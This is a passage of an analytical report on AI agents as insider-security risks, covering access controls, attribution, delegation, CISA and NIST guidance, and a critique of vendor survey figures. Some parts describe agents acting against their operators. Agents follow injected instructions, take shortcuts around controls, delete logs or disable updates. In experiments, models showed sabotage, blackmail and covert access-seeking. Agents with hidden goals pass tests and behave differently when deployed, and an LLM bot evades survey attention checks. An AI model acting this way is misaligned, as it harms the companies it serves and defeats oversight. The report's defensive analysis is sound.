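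Udell (2026), who runs the consultancy Control Risks, warns in *The Agentic Insider* that an agent optimising for speed may take shortcuts that bypass controls, while its actions all look legitimate because they fall within its permissions. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) also warns about agents that improvise with legitimate credentials, citing OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

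Besides shortcuts, some researchers are concerned about what *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls an "agentic insider threat", an agent whose training has left it with a goal that differs from what people intended. Such an agent would pass its safety tests and do good work under supervision, then act differently in situations that the tests didn't cover. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect it. But this follows from the definition, which includes only agents that behave correctly when tested, so it isn't evidence of how common such agents are. Tests can still catch an agent that splits payments whenever an approver is away, if somebody thinks to test for it.

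*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviour that researchers have seen from models in experiments, including sabotage, blackmail and covert attempts to gain more access. Most of these authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour. They caution that a model may not behave at work as it does in an adversarial test.

Security specialists disagree about how much of this a company needs to settle before it acts. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", which rules out hidden goals. Nadella sets models' goals aside and asks for controls that work either way. Nadella's approach seems sufficient for the split payment. A rule in the payment system that adds up all payments against the same invoice would have stopped the second instalment, whether the cause was a badly worded instruction or something in the model's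 training. Such a rule is harder to write for shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

### Working out who acted

The manufacturer later discovers a payment of $9,500 to a bank account that nobody recognises. The log shows only that the payment was made through the shared service account, which the agent, a nightly script and two members of staff all use. The log entry would be the same whether the agent followed an injected instruction, misread an invoice or took a shortcut, or an employee stole the money.

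*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which a company can fail to trace an agent's action to a responsible person:

- The agent uses a service account that several people share, or that isn't linked to anyone.
- The agent works for many people, and the company doesn't record whose task it was doing at the time.
- The company's identity system doesn't properly link the agent to an accountable person.

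If the payment agent had its own account, the script and the two employees could be ruled out, but the log still wouldn't show which employee had asked for the payment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes credentials that name both the person and the agent. One common token format has an "act" (actor) field that identifies the party acting on someone else's behalf. The payment system can then record which agent paid the invoice and on which manager's authority.

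Even if a log has both names, an investigator also needs the email the agent had just read to learn why it paid. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat evidence of where content came from as part of each tool call, along with the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and its inputs. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for this evidence. Nadella wants models to show their reasoning but concedes that nobody yet knows how to make them report it faithfully every time. Companies should keep tamper-proof, human-readable records so that they can reconstruct what happened without relying on the model.

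When an employee's account shows unusual activity, an investigator can compare it with that person's habits. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that behaviour can't identify an agent in this way, because the same prompt may lead to different actions each time. A company may not even know which agent it is investigating. The manufacturer might run twenty copies at the end of the month and replace the underlying model a week later. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, uses a method that avoids the question of whether the agent is still "the same" one. An investigator finds the token that authorised an action and traces it back through each delegation to a human principal.

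Such tracing works only if the chain of delegation stays intact. Udell describes "Russian Doll" risks, in which a person gives a task to an agent, which passes it to a second agent, which then deals with a supplier's agent. If agents lend each other their credentials along the way, the trail leads to the wrong agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, cover a defined scope and can't be transferred.

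### How an agent differs from an employee

The comparison with insiders is strongest for access. Pistillo and colleagues reduce official definitions of insider risk to a person having authorised access and being able to cause harm through their actions, intentionally or not. The payment agent meets both conditions, although it is not a person. Most official frameworks, like CISA's, refer to persons or personnel, so a company that follows them literally may leave agents out of its insider-risk programme. Pistillo and colleagues are right to call this a gap, but they go further and describe the risk from models as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. Preventing a fraudulent payment by an agent requires different measures from preventing one by a person, even though the loss is the same.

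Much of what keeps employees honest, such as the risk of losing their job or being prosecuted for theft, has no effect on an agent. People's motives also tend to last and often have causes that colleagues can notice, such as debts or a grievance. An agent's behaviour, however, may change from one email to the next if one contains an injected instruction, and again when the vendor updates the model. The QA post argues that an agent can do catastrophic harm without a motive, given conditions such as excessive permissions, poor oversight and manipulated inputs.

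Copies of one agent have the same weaknesses, so an email that deceives one is likely to deceive most of the others. By contrast, if fifty clerks received the same suspicious invoice, a few would probably call the supplier, and the company would learn of the fraud. The agents can also make many payments overnight, before anyone reviews them.

In other respects, a company has far more power over an agent than over its staff. It can test a copy on a thousand invented invoices before letting the agent handle any money. After an incident, it can give another copy the same email to see whether it also pays, and repeat the test because the result may vary. It can also record every tool call, whereas recording everything an employee does would be hard to justify. These records may contain personal data, however, and need protection.

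The company can also switch the agent off without a disciplinary hearing. Nadella compares this to an emergency brake and argues that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. The shutdown has to be quick, because stopping the payment agent won't recover money that has already been sent. The company must revoke the agent's credentials separately, or anyone who has obtained them can keep using them without the agent.

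### Which insider-risk methods carry over

Of the controls used for human insiders, limits on authority carry over best to agents. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, observes that a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account, because being able to do something is separate from being allowed to do it. By the same reasoning, the payment agent need not be allowed to change bank details, even if it reads invoices better than any clerk. The QA post adds least agency, an idea from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Least agency extends least privilege to what each tool can do, how often it may act and where it may run.

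Many accounts departments have one person prepare a payment and another approve it. This separation of duties loses much of its value if agents built on the same model do both jobs, since the approver may miss whatever the preparer missed. Nadella would not let any model be responsible for verifying its own work, and warns that having one opaque model watch another can produce "nested black boxes". A human approver avoids that problem but, after many invoices, may start approving them without reading them, which Goel calls approval fatigue. The manufacturer would do better to keep its managers for large or unusual payments and let fixed rules in the payment system handle the rest. Nadella's requirement that such rules sit outside the model follows a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions.

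Companies can also vet agents as they vet new employees, but vetting an agent once isn't enough because the vendor may replace its model within a month. Udell calls for "background checks" on agents, in which a company investigates the vendor, how the vendor built the model and which internal networks the agent may access. Under the Singapore Consensus, companies should attest an agent's credentials again when its model changes. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing in the setting where the model will work, followed by continuous monitoring.

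Monitoring for unusual behaviour is useful within limits. The payment agent has a narrow job, so a sudden rise in payments or new payees would stand out even though its individual actions vary, but a single false invoice for an ordinary amount would probably go undetected. Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast told a conference about an agent that ran on an employee's login, copied the organisation's files to a cloud storage account and kept running after the employee had left. According to TechTarget, security tools eventually detected the number of automated requests. This is a vendor's anecdote, but it shows what such monitoring can catch.

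Sanctions, appeals to loyalty and support for troubled employees don't work on software, but they still apply to the people who decide what the agent may do. The QA post suggests that the next insider threat could be a decision with no person attached to it. But in the payment example, people chose the shared account, the approval limit and the month-end deadline, and a company that blames a rogue agent for its losses may well leave all three unchanged.

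## The view that agents inherit familiar access problems

Companies were sharing accounts and granting too much access long before they had AI agents. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, a TechRadar opinion article, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If that is right, a company worried about agents should start by fixing the access controls it already has.

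### Old failings that agents expose

*AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them*, English's column for the firm Centric Consulting, describes how access controls weaken over time. Administrators copy permissions from one employee to the next, people change roles without losing their old access, and colleagues share files "temporarily". Staff learn to work around these shortcuts, but an agent can exploit them at machine speed.

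SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* explains why companies tolerated excess permissions for so long. An employee who uses 17 of 100 permissions is "a messy desk, not a crisis", because people have judgement, fear the consequences of misuse and need to sleep. An agent has none of these restraints, so the 83 unused permissions matter more.

Shared accounts are another familiar problem. *AI Agents Now Touch Twice the Data Anyone Approved*, from the security vendor Kiteworks, reports a survey in which 21% of organisations still ran agents on shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. Long-lived keys also become more dangerous, because an agent that reads a configuration file while fixing a program can find a key there and use it.

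Poor data classification, meaning missing or wrong sensitivity labels on files, used to matter less because staff rarely came across those files. A salary spreadsheet saved in a folder that the whole company can open might go unnoticed for years. But an agent that searches every folder its user can open might quote the spreadsheet in reply to an innocent question about budgets, and the access system would allow this because the user has permission to open the file.

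TechNadu's *AI Agents are Recreating the Access Problems that Broke Early Cloud Security* argues that access decisions made for speed tend to become permanent, as they did in the early years of cloud computing. A developer who gives an agent administrator rights to get a demonstration working, for example, may never go back and reduce them.

### How an agent compares with a service account

An AI agent's account is more like an ordinary service account than an employee's account, because both are used by software. A company might use a service account for a script that copies its customer database every night.

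| Feature | Ordinary service account | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Key, token or certificate | The same |
| Permission check | The system checks what the account may do | The same |
| Ownership | Often unclear once the creator leaves | The same |
| Choice of next action | Fixed by code until a developer changes it | Chosen by a model during the task |
| Text that it reads | Treated as data unless the program has a flaw | May be followed as an instruction |
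| Permissions needed | Can be worked out from the code | Hard to list in advance |
| Lifetime | Often years | Minutes to years; some agents create others |
| Normal activity | Usually repetitive | Can vary even for identical requests |

The fixed code gives a company some protection it may not have noticed. Suppose the backup script's account can delete customer records, but the script contains no code that deletes anything. The excess permission is harmless until somebody steals the key or changes the code. An agent with the same permission might delete records because it misread a request or followed instructions in an email. Cosgrove's headline is therefore too strong, because the agent adds new ways for a permission the company granted long ago to cause harm.

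Other differences are smaller than they look. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, argues that traditional access management fails because it assumes long-lived human accounts, while agents are short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once. Ordinary service accounts never fitted that assumption either. The account behind a company's website may act for thousands of customers, and programmers knew about the confused deputy problem long before language models. Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* quotes a Forbes article that calls agents "a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form", which seems about right.

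### The guidance from CISA and its allies

The most authoritative statement of this view is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and four allied agencies released on 1 May 2026. The agencies write that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should manage the security of these systems within existing frameworks, not as a separate discipline. CISA (2026) lists this recommendation first in its announcement.

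The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege risks** come from giving an agent too much access. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from insecure set-up. A support agent checks its permissions once, when it starts, and keeps relying on the answer after an attacker has compromised one of its components.
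- **Behaviour risks** arise when an agent acts in ways nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates because they require a restart.
- **Structural risks** come from the links between agents, tools and data. One agent invents a result, the next accepts it as true, and the error spreads.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can trace who or what caused an action, for instance because several agents each made part of a payment decision and their logs are in different places.

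Excess privilege and careless configuration are familiar from other software, and so are some of the other risks. To illustrate behaviour risks, the agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and can write to almost any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. Better judgement by the model might have prevented this, but so would an ordinary rule that stops the patching agent from writing to logs.

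An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents, including strong authentication, least privilege, expiring credentials, checks on suppliers and a tested incident response plan. Most of these measures would suit any important software. The agencies also recommend newer measures, such as testing whether a model exploits loopholes in its goals and checking whether an agent's objective has drifted from the approved one.

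The agencies don't seem to believe that existing practice is enough. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until standards and tests mature. If the familiar controls were enough, a company that had them could safely give an agent sensitive work. A post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, republished by New Business, also advises organisations to start small.

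### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

NIST also wants to build on existing approaches. Fisher and Galluzzo write in a NIST post that existing patterns for delegating access can accommodate many uses of agents. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists standards NIST might apply, including OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and Next Generation Access Control (NGAC). NGAC represents users, resources and rules in a single graph and can change permissions in response to events.

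The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing identity and access tokens to attackers. A second post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The demonstration project is still being planned. The NCCoE, which would run it, has published a summary of the comments. Its page now uses the term "SI agents", for "super intelligence", which can confuse anyone searching under the project's old name.

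Booth and colleagues ask the public some hard questions, such as how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent might convey what it intends to do. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. The first project will leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't cover how the manufacturer should deal with a supplier's agent.

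In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). Internet standards bodies are also still working on delegation. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes several sessions on the subject at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force and observes that AI brings back some poorly resolved problems at greater speed and scale.

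### What the established controls do

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend dozens of controls but give no figures for how much any of them reduces incidents. A company can test how some controls work, for example by presenting an expired token to a system and checking whether the system refuses it. This shows what the control blocks, but not how many incidents it will prevent, which also depends on how often tokens leak. Other controls work only if people notice problems or make good decisions, and the case for those rests mostly on professional judgement.

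**Inventory.** A security team can use a list of agents to find out whom to call, but the list doesn't stop anything by itself. The agencies propose regularly comparing it with the agents that are running and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on it. A company can test this by trying an unregistered key. But an agent running on an employee's login looks like the employee and gets through, so an inventory is weakest against the agents that staff set up without telling anyone.

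Giving an agent its own identity makes the logs clearer and lets the company suspend the agent without locking out staff who would otherwise share its account. The Coalition for Secure AI would also tie the identity to a digital signature of the agent's current code and model, and check it at every critical operation. If somebody tampers with the agent, the signature no longer matches. But prompt injection changes neither the code nor the model, so an agent following a planted instruction would pass the check.

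The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. If a thief finds a credential in a log file two days after an agent used it, a token valid for fifteen minutes will have expired, whereas a key valid for a year would still work. Expiry gives this protection even if nobody notices the theft. Short-lived credentials give much less protection against an attacker who controls the agent itself, because the agent can keep requesting new tokens.

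Narrow permissions limit the damage whether the cause is an attack, an error or a shortcut. A calendar agent that can open only the requesting user's meetings can't reveal anyone else's. The system should check permissions at each action, since an approval given when the agent started may be out of date. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) tested a program that decides what agents may do, and the program correctly limited delegated authority in every trial. The trials did not use live agents, and they show only that software can enforce such limits, not that companies will choose the right ones. A company could record for a month which permissions an agent uses and remove the rest, though it might then remove one that the agent needs only at the end of the year.

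The agencies want people to approve actions where a mistake would do serious damage, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. The evidence from older systems is discouraging. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* compares frequent approval requests to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker with a stolen password sends repeated login prompts until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. Approval probably works best when requests show exactly what will happen and are rare, though how rare is a matter of judgement.

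Logs help people find a bad payment and work out what caused it, but they can't stop one. The agencies would keep agents from writing to logs and have a person review any request to delete them before it goes ahead. Tallam's program also kept records, which revealed tampering as they were designed to. People may still not spot trouble in time, because agents produce long, repetitive logs in which important entries are easy to miss.

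With scheduled removal, an agent's access ends on a set date unless its owner renews it, so even forgotten agents lose access. As with short-lived credentials, a company can easily check that the access has stopped. The large share of never-used agents in Token Security's data suggests that many removals would disrupt nobody, but there is no comparable figure for the attacks they would prevent.

### Chains of delegation and sequences of permitted steps

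The main objection to relying on these controls is that ordinary access control asks whether one account may perform one action on one resource. Tallam argues that this is the wrong question for agents, and finds five limits in existing authorisation software:

- It judges each request separately, not the plan that the request belongs to.
- It checks a single identity, usually that of the latest caller, and discards the chain of people and agents behind it.
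- It has no built-in way to give an agent its delegator's powers minus some of them.
- It doesn't remember what the agent did earlier in the session.
- It can answer only "allow" or "deny".

For the problem of delegation, Tallam proposes calculating an agent's authority from the whole chain. If C₁ is the set of actions open to the person who gave the task, C₂ the set open to the first agent, and so on to the last agent, n, then the effective authority E is what all the sets have in common:

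E = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Expired permissions don't count. Suppose a manager at the manufacturer can read contracts, email suppliers and approve payments. The manager gives a task to a planning agent that can read contracts, email suppliers and search the web. The planning agent passes part of the task to a second agent that can read contracts, email suppliers and delete files. A system that checks only the second agent's permissions would let it delete files, although neither the manager nor the planning agent can. Under Tallam's rule, the second agent can only read contracts and email suppliers.

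Those two permissions are still enough to tell one supplier what its competitors charge. To prevent that, the system has to keep a record of what the agent has done during the session. Tallam suggests rules under which an agent that has read confidential content can't send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. Such a rule would stop the leak, but it would also keep the agent from answering a supplier's question about that supplier's own contract. The rule also works only if somebody has labelled the contracts as confidential, so even this newer kind of control can fail because of poor data classification, one of the old failings.

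A plain refusal is often too crude, so Tallam adds six other responses: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. Modifying the email could mean removing the competitors' prices and sending the rest. Only some actions can be rolled back. An email can't be unsent, and the assistant that removed a gym customer from a waiting list couldn't put the customer back, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

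Tallam's criticism is convincing for software that judges each request alone, but companies also have tools that take earlier events into account. A bank's daily withdrawal limit, for example, depends on what the customer did earlier that day. NGAC, one of the standards on NIST's list, supports delegation and can update permissions after an event, so it may address part of the problem. Tallam credits the idea of shrinking authority to older work, including macaroons, which are credentials whose holders can add restrictions but never remove them. Tallam also proposes building on existing authorisation software rather than replacing it.

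The objection is compatible with the view that agents inherit old problems, but it shows that cleaning up old permissions won't be enough for agents that combine sensitive data with outside communication or pass work to one another. Tallam's program makes each decision in a few millionths of a second, so delay is unlikely to be the obstacle to using it. Deciding which sequences of actions to forbid and labelling the data that the rules refer to takes the most work.

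### Which controls are worth their cost if the figures are too high

A company can decide on many of these controls without knowing how common agent incidents are. Let p be the yearly chance of a serious incident, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that expected loss that a control prevents, and c the control's yearly cost. The control pays for itself if

c < p × r × L

As an invented example, suppose an incident would cost $500,000 and a control halves the expected loss. If the control costs $2,000 a year, it pays for itself when the chance of an incident is above 0.8%. If it costs $100,000, the chance has to be above 40%. If a survey puts the chance at 50% but the true figure is 5%, the $2,000 control still pays for itself, but the $100,000 one loses money.

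Several of the established controls probably take little work. A company can revoke the credentials of agents that nobody uses and, before launching a new agent, give it its own identity, an owner, an expiry date and only the permissions it needs. Reducing access later is harder because people have come to rely on it. Keeping agents from altering logs is usually a one-time change. These measures also protect against stolen keys, departing employees and faulty scripts, so they would be worth having even if agents turned out to cause very few incidents.

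Requiring human approval is worthwhile for large payments, mass deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, where the potential loss is large and requests are few, but not for every tool call.

An inventory of every small automation, constant monitoring of all agents, and a system that tracks whole sessions and chains of delegation cost much more. A company can justify them first for agents with access to money, customer records or production systems. Extending them to an agent that summarises public news would make sense only if such agents cause far more harm than their access suggests, and the company would need reliable figures to make that decision.

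## The view that survey figures cannot carry the claims made from them

Most published figures on workplace agents come from surveys, and companies that sell security products paid for many of those surveys. Critics were questioning security surveys long before the surveys covered agents. Some of their objections seriously weaken the new figures, while others barely affect them.

### The criticism of cybercrime surveys

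In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley examined surveys that estimated how much money people lose to cybercrime and concluded that such surveys deserved "no faith whatever".

Their best-known argument is that a single exaggerated answer can greatly inflate a national estimate. If 1,000 people answer a survey about a population of 200 million, each stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the total. These errors don't cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 identity theft survey of almost 5,000 people, researchers threw out two implausible answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. The software company Gravitee also scaled up survey answers to reach its estimate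 of 1.5 million agents at risk.

A false answer can distort a total much more than a percentage. In a survey of 418 people, one false answer changes a percentage by about a quarter of a point, however extreme the answer is. The argument about huge losses therefore doesn't count against a claim that 65% of companies had an incident. But Florêncio and Herley also raised the problems of who responds to surveys and how many respondents answer correctly, which affect percentages too.

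Adam Shostack and Andrew Stewart had also concluded, in a book on security research, that surveys had "too many flaws to be useful as sources of evidence". Shostack later welcomed the 2011 paper in a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), though he wanted to "carve out, perhaps, a small exception" for some surveys. The risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue, in *The 2021 Security Outcomes report and better research methods*, objects mainly to how vendors find respondents. He argues that vendors who email their customers or run social media polls learn only about the people who answered, but publish the results as if they described the whole industry.

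### Sampling error

Suppose a researcher had a complete list of companies that use agents, drew 418 at random and got an answer from every one. The result would still differ somewhat from the true figure by chance. The usual margin of error is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. About 95 out of 100 random samples would give a result within m of the true share.

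TechIntelPro reports that 65% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Token Security had experienced an incident involving an agent. With 418 respondents, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 4.6 percentage points, which would put the true share between about 60% and 70%.

That range would be valid only for a random sample. In a typical online survey, people volunteer or respond to an advertisement, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to take part. The formula can't correct for this, but its result looks just as precise. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), allows researchers who didn't sample at random to publish a margin of error only if they define it and describe in detail the statistical model behind it. In his conference talk *Opt-in Online Research* (2026),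 the pollster Gary Langer quotes blunter AAPOR guidance that calls a margin of sampling error for volunteer samples "misleading".

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and online fraud, published a survey of 300 business leaders with a margin of error of ±5.6%. That is almost exactly what the formula gives for 300 randomly selected people who split evenly on a question, but Arkose doesn't describe any random selection. Martin-Vegue lists a missing margin of error as a warning sign. This advice can mislead when respondents are volunteers, because anyone can put the number of respondents into the formula, and a researcher who chooses not to may be more careful than one who does.

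People also tend to overestimate how much population size affects a survey's margin of error. The margin is at most 3.1 points for 1,000 random respondents and at most 4.4 for 500. SecurityWeek's *Can You Trust Security Vendor Surveys?* nevertheless says that a survey of 1,000 PC users has a much larger margin of error than one of 500 chief information security officers, because there are so many more PC users. The smaller survey would be more precise only if its 500 respondents made up more than half of all chief information security officers.

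### Who chooses to answer

A company that has just had trouble with an agent may be more willing than others to answer a survey about agents. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies had an incident, and that 30% of them respond, compared with 10% of the other 700. The researcher receives 90 responses from companies with an incident and 70 from companies without one. The survey then shows that 56% had an incident, although the true share is 30%.

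In general, if p is the true share and companies with an incident are k times as likely to respond as the others, the survey will show

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Inviting 10,000 companies instead of 1,000 doesn't help. The responses would split 900 to 700, which is still 56%, and the smaller margin of error would make that figure look more reliable.

Companies that have had an incident may instead be less likely to respond, because their lawyers tell them not to discuss it or their staff are embarrassed. If they were only a third as likely to respond as other companies, the same survey would show 12.5%.

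Florêncio and Herley found signs of a strong selection effect in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner. The survey's estimate of the number of victims was about ten times as high as estimates that didn't rely on surveys. There is no such cross-check for incidents involving agents. If companies with an incident had been three times as likely as other companies to answer the Token Security survey, a true share of 38% would have produced the reported 65%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possible error is several times larger than the 4.6 points from chance alone.

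### Wrong answers

Some respondents say yes when the true answer is no. They may misremember, exaggerate or understand the question more broadly than the researcher intended. One person in the Federal Trade Commission survey tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property as identity theft. A question about "security incidents" involving agents is similarly open to interpretation, since one manager may count an agent that emailed the wrong colleague and another may count only a data breach.

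For another illustration, suppose that 5% of companies had an incident and all of them say so, while 10% of the rest wrongly say that they had one. The survey shows

5% + (10% × 95%) = 14.5%

This figure is almost three times the true share, and about two in three yes answers are false. If no company had had an incident, the survey would still show 10%.

False positives distort a survey figure most when the event is rare, because nearly everyone is then in a position to give one. They distort a high figure much less. In the Token Security survey, 65% of companies reported an incident. If 10% of the companies without an incident had wrongly said yes, the true share would still be about 61%. Critics of a figure this high would have a stronger case if they questioned who responded and what respondents counted as an incident.

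### People and programs that pose as respondents

Researchers often buy answers from panels, which are pools of people paid to take surveys. Langer illustrates how this can go wrong with an invented respondent who will earn 67 cents for a five-minute survey. The respondent says yes to every hobby on a list to qualify, then picks a favourite from a list of parachute brands that don't exist.

Survey fraud is sometimes organised. The market research company Op4G and its offshoot Slice billed clients more than $10 million for work that contained fabricated answers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, in *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy*. The conspirators paid people they called "ants" to pose as suitable respondents and told them how to get past the screening questions. In later years, about 90%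 of the companies' revenue came from false data. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) explains that the scheme began because it was hard to find people who qualified for certain projects. Senior security staff at large companies are also hard to find, so companies that survey them about agents face the same temptation.

Honest sponsors can't always detect such problems. The Bible Society commissioned a YouGov survey that seemed to show young people in Britain returning to church. YouGov later admitted that it hadn't applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly, and that fraudulent respondents had shifted the main result by a few points. Langer notes that the Bible Society had no access to YouGov's checks and had relied on the company's assurances.

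Language models have made false answers cheaper to produce. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys as an invented person with a given age, income and education. It remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give matching answers, which would be easy in a survey about the dangers of AI agents.

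Westwood showed that such fraud is possible but did not measure how common it is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a program that passes one set of checks would still need to join a panel, build up a credible history there and avoid detection over many surveys. One of these authors works for the panel company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found probable machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't verify the result because Prolific had not let them use its detection tool.

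In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person to see how often humans fail, and 2.4% did. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, accessed through CloudResearch. Some of the failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Mechanical Turk respondents also rated using AI to complete surveys as far more ethical than the people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the responses that had failed.

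These studies used general survey platforms, and there is no evidence that false respondents distorted any survey about workplace agents. But the platforms differ so much that readers need to know which one a survey used, and sponsors of agent surveys often do not name it.

### The Aembit survey

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online for Aembit, a company that sells identity and access management for agents. The earlier figure that 74% think agents often receive more access than they need comes from this survey. The alliance announced the results in a press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), where "more than two-thirds" refers to 68%.

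*The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), by the alliance's Hillary Baron, contains the full results. In the survey, 32% of respondents could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from those of people. The 68% described as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" them are all the other respondents, including any who chose a lesser degree of clarity. Somebody who can usually tell the two apart could therefore be counted in the 68%. Baron keeps the word "very" in the detailed findings but drops it in the executive summary.

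In the same survey, 68% of respondents can't very clearly distinguish agents from people, yet 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or to whoever started them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% (68 + 69 − 100) belong to both groups.

These answers are compatible, because even when a shared account hides who acted, an investigator may be able to work it out from the task running at the time. Together, the two results suggest that many companies find attribution slow or uncertain, whereas the headline alone suggests that they can't do it.

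Part of the difference comes from how Baron counts. The 69% includes the 44% of respondents who only "somewhat" agreed that they can trace agents' actions. If Baron had counted only the strongest answer, as in the 68% figure, 75% of respondents would have counted as unable to confidently trace what their agents do. The table shows several of the survey's results counted both ways, and which version appears in the executive summary.

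| What respondents reported | Strongest answer only | Two strongest answers | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents often receive more access than they need | 21% | 74% | 74% |
| Agents create access routes that are hard to monitor | 28% | 79% | 79% |
| They apply their access rules consistently to agents | 22% | 54% | 22% |
| They are confident that agents have defined identities and suitable access | 17% | 57% | 57% |
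| Their policies distinguish agents from human users | 30% | 64% | Neither |
| They can trace an agent's actions | 25% | 69% | Neither |

The summary gives the broad count for the two worrying statements at the top but the narrow count for the reassuring statement about access rules, although a majority said they apply the rules at least mostly consistently. The 57% who expressed confidence are an exception, but Baron uses that figure to argue that confidence exceeds the controls behind it. Each choice is defensible on its own and none requires bad faith, but together they make the summary bleaker than the answers.

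The press release contains a plainer mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance subtracted the 15% of respondents who said that agents aren't used in production and announced that 85% of organisations use them there. But 18% had said that they don't use agents at all, so at most 82% could be using them in production. The 85% presumably includes people who didn't know or whose companies have no agents.

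The alliance also treats each respondent as an organisation. It writes that a third of organisations "do not know" how often they replace their agents' credentials, but the survey found that a third of respondents were unsure. Someone who monitors networks may well not know this even if a colleague in the identity team does. *Introducing the Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a blog post by Kaplan, Aembit's director of content marketing, likewise describes the respondents as "more than 200 organizations".

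Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the alliance's analysts interpreted the results. Sponsors can influence a survey most easily through the questions. For example, 81% agreed, correctly, that prompt manipulation could cause an agent to reveal credentials. Anyone familiar with prompt injection would probably agree, but their agreement doesn't show how often it happens. Another question asked which capabilities would most help companies use more agents safely. The options that Baron lists nearly all concern identity, access or monitoring, so the answers can't show whether respondents would rather spend money on something else, such as staff training.

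The survey is more useful on how companies set up their agents' access. Of the respondents, 43% said that agents use shared service accounts, 36% that agents have their own identity and 31% that agents run under a person's identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Security professionals are well placed to know this, and the figures don't depend on where an analyst draws the line between "somewhat" and "strongly". They are still imprecise, because the Kiteworks survey asked what looks like a similar question and only 21% reported agents on shared credentials or broad service accounts, about half the 43% found here.

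### Opinions and forecasts in the Arkose survey

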